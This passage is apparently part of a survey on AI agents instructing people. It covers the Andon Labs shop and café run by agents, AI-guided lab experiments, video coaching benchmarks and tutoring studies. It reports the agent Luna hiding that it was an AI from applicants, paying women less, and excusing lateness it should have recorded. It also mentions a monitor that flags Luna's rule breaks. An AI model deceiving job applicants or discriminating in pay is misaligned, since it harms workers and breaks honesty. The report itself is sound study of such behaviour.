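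The *RentAHuman* page on the website of Y Combinator, the company's investor, describes live projects that include collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. In the data work, the customer is an AI company, which is different from an AI agent being the boss. The laundromat sounds closer to an agent running a business, but the page gives no results.

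Other companies, including Duckbill, Dazzle and Wajo, have people ready for jobs that an AI assistant can't finish, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which relays a CNBC report from November. Duckbill's API splits a job into smaller parts that people can do reliably, so each person needs less instruction. More than three years after the TaskRabbit test, Wajo uses people to solve CAPTCHAs and make phone calls.

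At Dazzle, a customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The software confused the two kinds of glass and began considering whether the tabletop would fit the window. A human contractor noticed the mistake and took over. A stranger who had seen only a listing for a sheet of glass with its measurements could not have noticed it.

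## How agents manage employees over weeks and months

An agent that manages employees from day to day has to remember what it asked for, notice whether it was done, and give new instructions that agree with the old ones. A one-off job, such as photographing a shop front for $25, needs only one good listing, and the worker may never hear from the agent again. Few agents have managed employees for long. The fullest record comes from Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run since April 2026 by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models.

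Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by message, email and phone. News Anyway reports that a second system compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff, whom Luna calls "the Board", can then step in through Slack.

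Nearly everything known about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which decides what to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. The company also builds its reputation by finding faults in agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how its staff searched the messages of earlier vending-machine agents for signs of new abilities and misbehaviour. Andon Labs therefore has reasons to publicise Luna's mistakes as well as its successes, but its blog posts are unlikely to describe ordinary days when everybody understood what to do.

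### Hiring the staff

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed about 20 people in calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off. It offered some of them work after one call. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), it turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. By the time of the dismissal, Luna had hired three people, one of whom spoke to the reporter for Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

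Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that putting this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant said the camera was off, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. Applicants need to know this for practical as well as ethical reasons, since an AI manager can't unlock the door or cover a shift. Success reports that Luna also set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired.

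### Contractors, opening weekend and an outage

Finding painters seems to have been harder for Luna than briefing them by phone. It once picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with Yelp's location menu. It also arranged rubbish collection and had the security company ADT install an alarm system. Firms like these have their own procedures and ask for whatever they need, so a customer can get good results without explaining much.

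Luna commissioned a mural that included the shop's logo, a moon with a face. Luna could not reproduce its own design, so the face came out slightly different on the mural and on each type of merchandise.

The first serious problem with employees came on the Saturday after the grand opening, when nobody was scheduled to work. The Next Web reports that Luna had lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in, while Método Viral reports that Luna had failed to organise the shifts in time. Luna sent a burst of messages, tried to rearrange the schedule, and eventually persuaded one worker to cover the afternoon.

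In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy two mugs at the shop. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or a payment app because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent them payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

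### The handbook and the late employee

Luna wrote an employee handbook after somebody asked whether the shop had basic rules. Under its attendance policy, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna used the handbook at first, and updated the rules when it saw an employee on camera looking at a phone during a quiet hour.

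Luna then lost track of them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna formally recorded only six of these. One morning, when the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna answered "no problem at all", asked them not to rush, and said that the hour from 10 to 11 was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. This was probably the Sunday when the same employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late, since 11:08 is 68 minutes after ten.

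Luna's replies also undermined the policy because it counted only *unexcused* late arrivals, and an employee who read "no problem at all" could reasonably conclude that Luna had excused this one. A human manager who wanted to be kind could have written that the shop would open late today, that this counted as a late arrival, and that a third would mean a warning.

Like the lead agent in Anthropic's research system, Luna has to keep notes outside its context window and look them up. In a blog post quoted by Barmann, Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". But the text still existed, because Luna found it when Andon Labs asked it to search. A late arrival had not prompted Luna to look for a rule on lateness.

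### How Luna came to recommend dismissal

Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was still a good fit, according to the company's post of 14 August 2026, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. Luna proposed a documented verbal warning about punctuality and accurate timekeeping. It reasoned that dismissal would be premature because there was "no prior formal step on file", and invited the company to correct it.

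Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the full record and recommended letting the employee go, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning followed by a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, accepted it and carried it out. Luna had advised that it would be best to break the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

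Accounts differ on who had given the earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training, while Mint reports that it excused each late arrival and gave no warning at first. If Luna held the formal conversations itself, it had lost the record of them as well as the handbook. If people at Andon Labs held them, nobody had told Luna, the manager, about them, and its first recommendation was sensible given what it knew.

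In two other incidents, the employee ignored Luna's instructions. Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Later the employee, alone in the shop, wrote that they were going out. Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", explained that nobody else was there, and told them to turn back if they had already left. The door camera then showed an empty shop with the door open. In its report, Luna described this incident as support for a separation that the company had already approved, so the incident can't have caused that decision.

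Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Barmann thinks the people running the experiment more or less led Luna to its decision, and asking whether someone is "still a good fit" does hint at an answer. Andon Labs concedes part of this, calling the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act" in a passage quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

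The sources also disagree about which model Luna was running when it decided on the dismissal. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have been the model in use when the shop opened, but Andon Labs' own announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, names Claude Opus 4.8. Luna was running Claude Fable 5 by the time of a July incident, which News Anyway places after the dismissal. An employee said they would be half an hour late, stopped replying, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna wrote "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as no issue, so the newer model had not fixed the problem.

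### The same case put to seven models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal case with seven models, three times each. The results come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report on the post. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not dismiss anyone, the company tested that model too and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, which is consistent with the result but doesn't establish its cause.

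The replay tests what a model decides once somebody has raised the question. Luna's problem was that it didn't raise the question during weeks of late mornings, and three short runs per model can't show whether another model would have raised it.

Andon Labs also replayed the search for a replacement, and the models were far too willing to hire. The candidate had missed the first scheduled interview and changed jobs often, yet all 21 runs recommended hiring them, and the models treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's behaviour, 18 of the 21 runs decided to check references first. In the real case, Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway, then again recommended hiring them. In the replay, 17 of 21 runs did the same. Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference,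 which Luna could not get, so the candidate was not hired.

One explanation for both results is that models tend to go along with what the question suggests. They approve a candidate when asked about hiring, and find grounds for dismissal when asked to reconsider an employee. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals are evidence against this explanation, as is Luna's first answer, which was milder than the question suggested.

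### Other experiments with AI managers

In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and handles hiring and stock, while human baristas make and serve the coffee. According to Fortune, Mona advertised the barista job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. By early May, the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 of its original budget remained.

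Mona had as much trouble with the kitchen as with the staff. Besides the eggs that nobody could cook, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly. The baristas knew what a sandwich needed, but evidently nobody asked them before the order went out. According to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison, they responded by setting up a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases.

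Mona was as lenient as Luna. According to TechFeed, an earlier Andon Labs post reported that the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved shifts on seven consecutive days, which may have broken California labour law. The agents use models from different companies, so the leniency isn't unique to Claude. It could still come from something the two experiments share, such as how Andon Labs prompts its agents.

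Outside Andon Labs, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents, which gave tasks to a human intern and then forgot about them. An intern in this position may understand the assignment but not know whether anybody wants the result. Ratliff's account, like Andon Labs's, is a story about his own experiment.

In an experiment from May 2025, people worked in the video game Minecraft under either an AI manager or human managers. The manager evaluated their work and set their pay, but didn't explain how to do the work. The AI manager set wages 40% lower than the human managers did, without reducing the workers' motivation. This suggests that an AI manager could save an employer money without being good at giving instructions, at least in a game, where workers don't depend on their wages for a living.

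### Which failures better instructions would have prevented

The table sorts the main incidents into unclear instructions, lost memory, poor follow-up and weak judgement. Several could go under more than one heading. The last column covers whether the agent could have avoided the failure by choosing or wording its instructions better.

| Incident | Main failure | Would better instructions have prevented it? |
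|---|---|---|
| Employee unable to take payment while Luna was offline | Unclear instructions | Yes, if they also gave the employee authority to take money |
| Different faces on the logo | Unclear instructions | Probably, if everyone had received the same image |
| Contradictory emails to the mug buyers | Unclear instructions | Yes, though the payment links would still have failed |
| No staff on the first Saturday | Lost memory, or poor planning | No |
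| Forgotten handbook | Lost memory | Only if Luna's notes to itself count as instructions |
| Forgotten tasks for the intern | Lost memory | No |
| Late arrivals without warnings | Poor follow-up | Partly |
| Snacks on the company card | Poor follow-up | Partly, since Luna first approved the trip |
| Painter in Afghanistan | Weak judgement | No |
| Lower pay for women | Weak judgement | No |
| Canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Weak judgement | No, but asking the baristas might have |
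| Recommending a candidate without references | Weak judgement | No |

The outage is the clearest case for better instruction. An employee whose manager is offline can rely only on instructions they already have, like a subagent that cannot ask questions while it works. A short note by the till could have explained how to take a payment and where to record it. To leave that note, Luna would have had to foresee that it might be unreachable, which is part of knowing what a recipient will need.

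Lost memory is partly a problem of instruction, because Luna depends on notes from earlier sessions whenever it starts work with an empty or partly filled context window. After a change of model, a different system reads those notes. A handbook filed under "handbook" is little help to a reader who doesn't know it exists. Luna would have seen the policy on the mornings when it mattered if the daily checklist had included a line such as "if anyone is late, count their late arrivals this month and apply the attendance rule". Better software could also solve this by retrieving the handbook automatically, without Luna becoming any better at explaining things.

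Clearer wording could have prevented some of the damage with the late employee. Luna's messages were easy to understand, but in them Luna told the employee that lateness was acceptable. If Luna had mentioned the policy, the employee might have changed their behaviour or at least expected consequences. But clarity alone may not be enough. The order to stay in the shop gave the reason, the action required and what to do if the order arrived too late, and the employee left anyway. A manager in that position needs consequences it is prepared to apply, or a person who can come and staff the shop.

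Luna had nobody to instruct when it recommended the unsuitable candidate, so better instructions from Luna could not have prevented the mistake. Andon Labs then stopped Luna from recommending the candidate by giving it a plain condition that it could check. The company did so only after watching Luna make the mistake, which limits how far an employer could rely on the same method with less supervision.

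These incidents can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, because odd ones like the painter in Afghanistan get retold, while vague messages that workers figure out for themselves go unreported. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires gave one of the few accounts that didn't come from the company. He called it the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". His main worry was that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. His account suggests that Luna managed him too little rather than confusingly, though he was one part-time worker talking about a job he still had.

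## How AI systems guide people through hands-on technical work

The shop workers and baristas in Andon Labs' experiments mostly knew how to do their jobs, so their AI managers seldom had to explain the work itself. In a laboratory, the instructions are about the work itself. An AI system proposes an experiment, and a scientist carries it out and sends back the measurements, which the system uses to decide what to propose next. An orchestrator and its subagents follow much the same cycle, but a laboratory round can take days and uses up materials. The system also can't see what happened at the bench, so it depends on the scientist's report.

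### An outline that scientists had to complete

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin to run this loop for drug discovery. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's search for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to investigate. Its top-ranked mechanism was the failure of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. Robin suggested a way to measure this in the laboratory, then reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 drugs that might help.

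The scientists tested the top five candidates. Robin had told them what to test and roughly how, but Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that its outlines are not precise enough to carry out as protocols. The scientists looked up a concentration for each drug in the literature and used the highest where they found several. Robin had suggested feeding the cells with labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because those were available. They also had to tell Robin what kind of analysis to run on the results, and its analysis agent needed carefully written prompts from experts to be reliable.

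In a second round, the scientists tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. Robin calculated that it increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment gave 1.75-fold. The two analyses followed similar steps, except that the human one also removed background signal, and there was too little of that to explain the gap. The drug increased clearing in both analyses, but a system that overestimates an effect fourfold could easily send scientists after the wrong candidate in the next round.

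Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, write that people ran the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This is slightly exaggerated. The central idea and the choice of drugs came from Robin, but the scientists chose the doses and changed the test. Their 2026 update reports that *Nature* has published the work, with further tests in human cells. These laboratory results don't show that ripasudil helps patients.

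### Fifty-seven suggestions from GPT-5

OpenAI ran a more tightly controlled version of the loop with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, a routine method of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. Over five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of the joining reaction, 8 to 10 per round. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies that grew, and gave the best results back to the model. The prompts were the same in every round, and people added only clarifying questions. In a separate single round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria.

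GPT-5 specified which ingredients to use, when to add them, and how long each stage should last. Its best joining reaction improved efficiency 2.6-fold and used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. A much simpler change to how scientists handled the bacteria improved efficiency 36-fold. Together, the changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

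The scientists' contribution is easier to overlook here than in Robin's case. They put off reactions that needed materials the laboratory didn't have. They also retested the eight most promising joining reactions, because the first screen had measured each one only once, which gave GPT-5 no way to tell luck from a real improvement. Many did less well the second time. OpenAI explains that one lucky result could carry a whole family of reactions into later rounds.

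OpenAI also gave two of the protocols to a laboratory robot, which used a language model to turn plain English into movements. When the robot carried out the stage that gets DNA into the bacteria, one of GPT-5's early variants gave a 2.13-fold improvement, close to the 2.39-fold improvement scientists got. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did. Its results were good enough to show which method was better, but the written protocol wasn't enough for it to match a scientist's yield. Some of the gap may reflect manual skills that scientists never write down. OpenAI also mentions imprecise liquid handling and poor temperature calibration, which better instructions might not fix.

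The 79-fold gain measures the quality of GPT-5's ideas more than its skill at explaining them. OpenAI didn't vary the wording of the protocols or ask scientists to optimise the method without GPT-5. LabWorkBench, a newer test, measures whether a model can connect changes in real laboratory protocols to their results. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% on it, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This knowledge is useful for an instructor, but the score doesn't show what a person could do with the model's advice.

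### A trial with 153 beginners

Trained scientists carried out both of these projects. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people without that training. The answer matters for biosecurity because a model that could guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work might also help someone who wanted to cause harm.

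In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked individually on five tasks that together model producing a virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each participant was in.

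Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) without them. Too few people succeeded to show that models made any difference or to rule out a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

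The results for partial progress are more favourable. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to models makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

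The chat records suggest that results were mixed partly because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers for a task that depended on exact DNA sequences and matching materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Their opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

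Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are better learned by watching than by reading. AI systems can't yet reliably produce their own demonstrations. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video models on laboratory procedures and found that they often reproduced the scene and equipment but left out actions, put them in the wrong order or made them hard to see.

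### What an expert can repair

Suppose the instruction is "Fit a new brake cable to the bicycle and set the tension." A mechanic knows how to cut the outer casing to length, and squeezes the lever hard a few times to settle the new cable. A beginner does only what is written, and the brake is slack the next day. If the instruction also gives the wrong direction for turning the adjuster, the mechanic feels the lever loosen and turns the adjuster back. The beginner may think they have the wrong cable.

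Robin's scientists made the first kind of repair when they worked out the missing doses. Hong and colleagues think beginners struggle particularly with the second kind, because they can't tell when a model is wrong or don't know what to ask next. Models also appear more capable on biology benchmarks than when beginners use them, perhaps because experts wrote the benchmark questions in precise technical language. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it because it had no expert group. Participants with a little more biology experience didn't clearly get more from the models.

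The projects also differed in how often the model had to be right. A search for a better method can succeed with one good idea. If each of GPT-5's 44 joining reactions had had a 5% chance of being an improvement, the chance of finding at least one would have been 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%. But a beginner with a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right has only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finishing, because every step has to work. A model could therefore be an excellent source of experiments for scientists and a poor guide for a beginner, even if its answers to the beginner were right much more often than its suggestions to the scientists.

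Expertise can also lead people to reject useful instructions. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from a handling change that researchers usually avoid because they consider the cells fragile. A scientist who felt free to correct the protocol might well have left it out. The rules of the experiment required the scientists to carry it out, and they found that the cells could tolerate it.

An AI system could watch for mistakes that beginners can't notice themselves. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, which displays instructions in a mixed-reality headset while someone makes microscopic structures on a silicon wafer. The system tracks the equipment, its readings and the user's hands. With this guidance, a first-time user completed an etching process with accuracy that APEX's developers describe as comparable to experts'. This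 is one person's result, so it shows that such guidance can work but not how often it does.

### Coaching someone through a camera

Researchers have begun to test live guidance on larger collections of video, often recorded with head-mounted cameras. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,458 recordings of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. A model receives the last 60 seconds of video and a record of the conversation so far, then either speaks or stays silent. It has to recognise when a step is finished and give the next instruction, and it has to notice mistakes and explain how to fix them. A good correction may differ from the original instruction. For example, someone who has added two teaspoons of salt instead of half a teaspoon needs to know how to make up for the excess.

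In one recording, a person making a pizza in a mug asks for the steps and a warning about any mistakes. About five minutes in, the AI coach should point out that the recipe needs marinara sauce, not salsa. GPT-5.2 told the person to spread a tablespoon of pizza sauce. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned marinara, but only as part of the next instruction. Another model went straight to the microwave step.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 33.0 out of 100 when it had to give an instruction, 23.1 when it had to give a correction and 20.2 when it had to point out an error. Liu and colleagues found that ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 was also weaker on errors and corrections. The small gap between Gemini's two lower scores doesn't establish which task is harder, and a model usually has to notice a mistake before it can explain how to fix it.

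The table below shows how often five models spoke at the wrong time. The first column is a percentage of the moments when guidance was needed, and the second is a percentage of the moments when silence was right, both calculated from the published results.

| Model | Silent when guidance was needed | Spoke when silence was right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% | 37.8 |
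| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% | 45.7 |
| Dispider | Almost 100% | 0% | 43.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro missed about 35% of the interventions it should have made. Liu and colleagues report 22%, but that is missed interventions as a share of all the moments tested, including those when the model should have been silent. The overall score is a poor measure of coaching because it gives full marks for correct silence. Dispider, a model built for live video, almost never spoke and still scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

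When models spoke at about the right moment, their guidance was of fairly similar quality. Apart from the models built for live video, their average content scores ranged only from 57.5 to 66.6, although their timing varied widely. Liu and colleagues conclude that deciding when to intervene limits these systems more than knowing what to say. Training Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on their videos didn't solve the problem. The share of the time it interrupted needlessly fell from 88% to 56%, but its rate of missed interventions rose from 12% to 37%.

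Real use would be harder than the main test, which gave each model a record of what a good coach would have said up to that point. When models had to rely on their own earlier messages instead, Doubao missed interventions at 50.9% of all moments tested, up from 6.1%. When Liu and colleagues asked for a decision every second, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro spoke needlessly at nearly half of all moments.

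The benchmark has two weaknesses. First, a language model wrote the reference messages from notes about each recording, and some are odd. One "correction" in the pizza video reminds the person to use a clean, dry measuring spoon but doesn't mention anything wrong with the spoon. Second, the people in the recordings can't respond to the model, so the test doesn't show whether its advice would have helped them. Qualcomm's cooking dataset, which *OmniInteract* (2026) uses in a wider test of live assistants, avoids the first problem because people annotated the instructions and feedback by hand. The results in *OmniInteract* were no more encouraging. On requests that needed continuing guidance, one live model earned 1.6% of the credit available for responding when it should.

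A model can also appear to respond to what the person is doing when it is only following the recipe. If most people take two minutes to chop an onion, a model that gives the prompt "now heat the oil" after two minutes will often be right without using any visual input. *Speak When You See It* (2026) argues that assistants should wait for visual evidence instead of relying on the clock. It adapts a check from research on detecting mistakes, in which a system has to outperform a control given only the current step, the time elapsed and what usually happens. Visual evidence matters most for beginners, because the clock is least reliable when someone is doing the task badly.

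Current systems are therefore limited most by their ability to notice what a person is doing, especially when it is wrong, and to speak at that moment. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, similarly describes current models as brittle at detecting mistakes as they happen, and identifies this as the ability an interactive assistant needs most. Newer models may do better than those in these tests.

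Even with better vision, a guide will still need to ask questions, because people do things outside the camera's view. It can ask whether the user added the salt, for example, but *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) points out that frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the task. The paper suggests letting users change how much help they get, since someone may want detailed guidance while learning and only occasional reminders later.

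## Whether briefing machines and teaching people are the same skill

Suppose a customer without a receipt returns a lamp to a shop run by an agent. The agent could have a subagent search the sales records, tell a temporary worker at the till what to type, or train a permanent employee to handle returns. Each needs the refund rules, but the agent can't make the same assumptions about all three recipients.

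| | Subagent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Broad and the same in every copy, but nothing about this shop | Varies between people, and includes whatever they can see at the till |
| Memory between tasks | None, unless the software saves notes | Lasting but unreliable |
| Cost of a retry | Usually small | Wages, goodwill and sometimes materials |
| Questions | Only if the software allows them | Usually possible, though people may be too hurried or embarrassed to ask |
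| Motivation | Hardly matters | Pay, interest or a reason to learn |
| Right to refuse | None, though safety training may make it decline | Can decline, quit or ignore the instruction |

How an agent learns to instruct depends partly on how much is lost when an attempt fails. AOrchestra's orchestrator could try the zodiac question ten times with little loss, correcting its briefs after each failure. But a worker who refunds the wrong customer has given away the shop's money, and a scientist who follows a bad protocol may lose days. An orchestrator that has only briefed subagents may be good at correcting a brief but poor at getting it right the first time.

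Some of the other differences don't depend much on whether the recipient is human. Feng and colleagues' subagents can ask for what they need, while the employee at Andon Market had nobody to ask when Luna was offline. The temporary worker will be gone next week, so the agent benefits no more from what they remember than from what a subagent remembers. Motivation and the right to refuse do distinguish people from machines. For example, Luna's employee read an explicit order to stay in the shop and left anyway.

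### What the two skills share

An agent instructing a person or another AI agent has to find out what information the recipient lacks, put the steps in a workable order and check that the recipient has understood. If the task is to refund a lamp, a subagent may lack the date of purchase, and a temporary worker may lack the code that opens the till. Testing the lamp has to come before the refund, because the customer will leave afterwards. Asking the worker to explain what they are about to do can catch the same misunderstandings as asking the subagent for its plan.

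Current models seem to be weak at finding out about the person they are teaching. *TeachLM* (2025) measured how much relevant information models uncovered about a student's background, such as their goals and whether they could program. Most scored between 40% and 45%. The models also did most of the talking, leaving students only 5–15% of it. The problem may be that models don't ask, since they can use information about a learner when they have it. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), models' teaching choices matched those of a mathematically ideal teacher better than those of a teacher following a rule of thumb. But prompts that had changed how people taught did not consistently improve the models' teaching, and made some models worse.

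Unlike an orchestrator, a tutor also needs to keep a pupil interested and to withhold answers so that the pupil works them out. The trainee at the till might learn more from "How could you tell that she bought it here?" than from being told to search for her card number, whereas an orchestrator should simply give a subagent the card number.

*Sherpa* shows how much has to be added to training to make a teacher withhold answers. It trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on conversations about mathematics problems with a much smaller student model. The reward was the student's accuracy after the lesson minus its accuracy without one. A separate model blocked any message that revealed the answer, whereas Cetin and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty. Most of the simulated students also had a hidden preference, such as wanting to see the overall plan or to compare two methods. If a message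 didn't suit the preference, the software blocked it and returned a complaint, and the teacher had to work out from the complaint what the student wanted.

Students answered 48.6% of the problems correctly after lessons from the untrained teacher, 52.0% after lessons from a teacher trained only on students without preferences, and 69.0% after lessons from the teacher trained on varied students. Much of the last teacher's advantage comes from the test's design, because the test students also rejected lessons that didn't suit them. However, that teacher did better even with a student that had no preference (76.2% against 63.1%). Practice at finding out what different recipients need seems to have improved its explanations in general, and an orchestrator could benefit from the same practice.

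### Does subject skill bring teaching skill with it?

There would be little to gain from training either kind of instruction separately if good problem-solvers were automatically good teachers. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on solving school mathematics problems and on replying to students who had made mistakes. A scoring model compared each reply with one from a human teacher. The last two columns below show how often the tested model's reply scored higher, first with a simple prompt and then with a prompt that listed good teaching behaviours, such as asking guiding questions.

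| Model | Problems solved | Preferred, simple prompt | Preferred, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a tutoring model | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model | 60% | 64% | 63% |

Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between expertise and teaching. The mathematics model fits this description, but across all eight models the correlation between the first two columns is only about −0.06. Without the mathematics model, it is about +0.3. There are too few models for either figure to mean much. GPT-4o's jump from 50% to 82% suggests that it could already reply like a teacher and did so when asked.

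These scores are weak evidence of briefing skill. Macina and colleagues trained the scoring model to give higher scores to guiding questions and lower scores to replies that contain parts of the solution. A subagent's brief should contain any part of the solution that the orchestrator already has, so a perfect brief could score close to zero.

Newer studies disagree about how closely the two skills are linked. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that leading models do well on tasks with checkable answers but struggle to apply teaching principles, and describe a trade-off. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce most of the teaching material and to judge the replies, so the results may partly reflect that model's standard for good teaching. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that larger models generally received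 higher ratings for teaching quality and came close to expert tutors on average. Replies that pressed students for accuracy and reasoning tended to be rated higher, and polite replies lower.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges. All 13 found nearly every error in the students' work. But some models rejected up to half of the correct student solutions to problems they had solved themselves, and a model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted whether it did this. An orchestrator with this fault would throw away good reports from its subagents.

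*Sherpa*'s results on MathTutorBench suggest that a model can become a better tutor without getting worse at solving problems. Training raised the teacher's average score for its replies from 52.5% to 79.2%, while its problem-solving score stayed about the same (92.1% before and 93.2% after). But its accuracy at locating a student's first mistake fell from 37.1% to 30.3%. Locating mistakes is part of finding out what the recipient lacks, which orchestrators also need to do. Training a model to tutor could therefore improve how it explains more than it improves the skill that tutoring and briefing share.

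These studies all rate what the teacher writes, whereas *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured what people learned. In the study, 2,383 people took a test based on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone then took a second test with different questions. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Their average gain was statistically equivalent to that from human tutors, though the study did not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

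Some models that ranked low for lesson planning and teaching style still produced gains as large as the human tutors'. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped by letting students get through more practice. They had no group that practised alone, so practice may account for much of the gain with both human and model tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, concludes that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality do not prove that anyone has learned. The apparent trade-off between solving and teaching may therefore be mostly a matter of style.

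### Giving people and machines the same instructions

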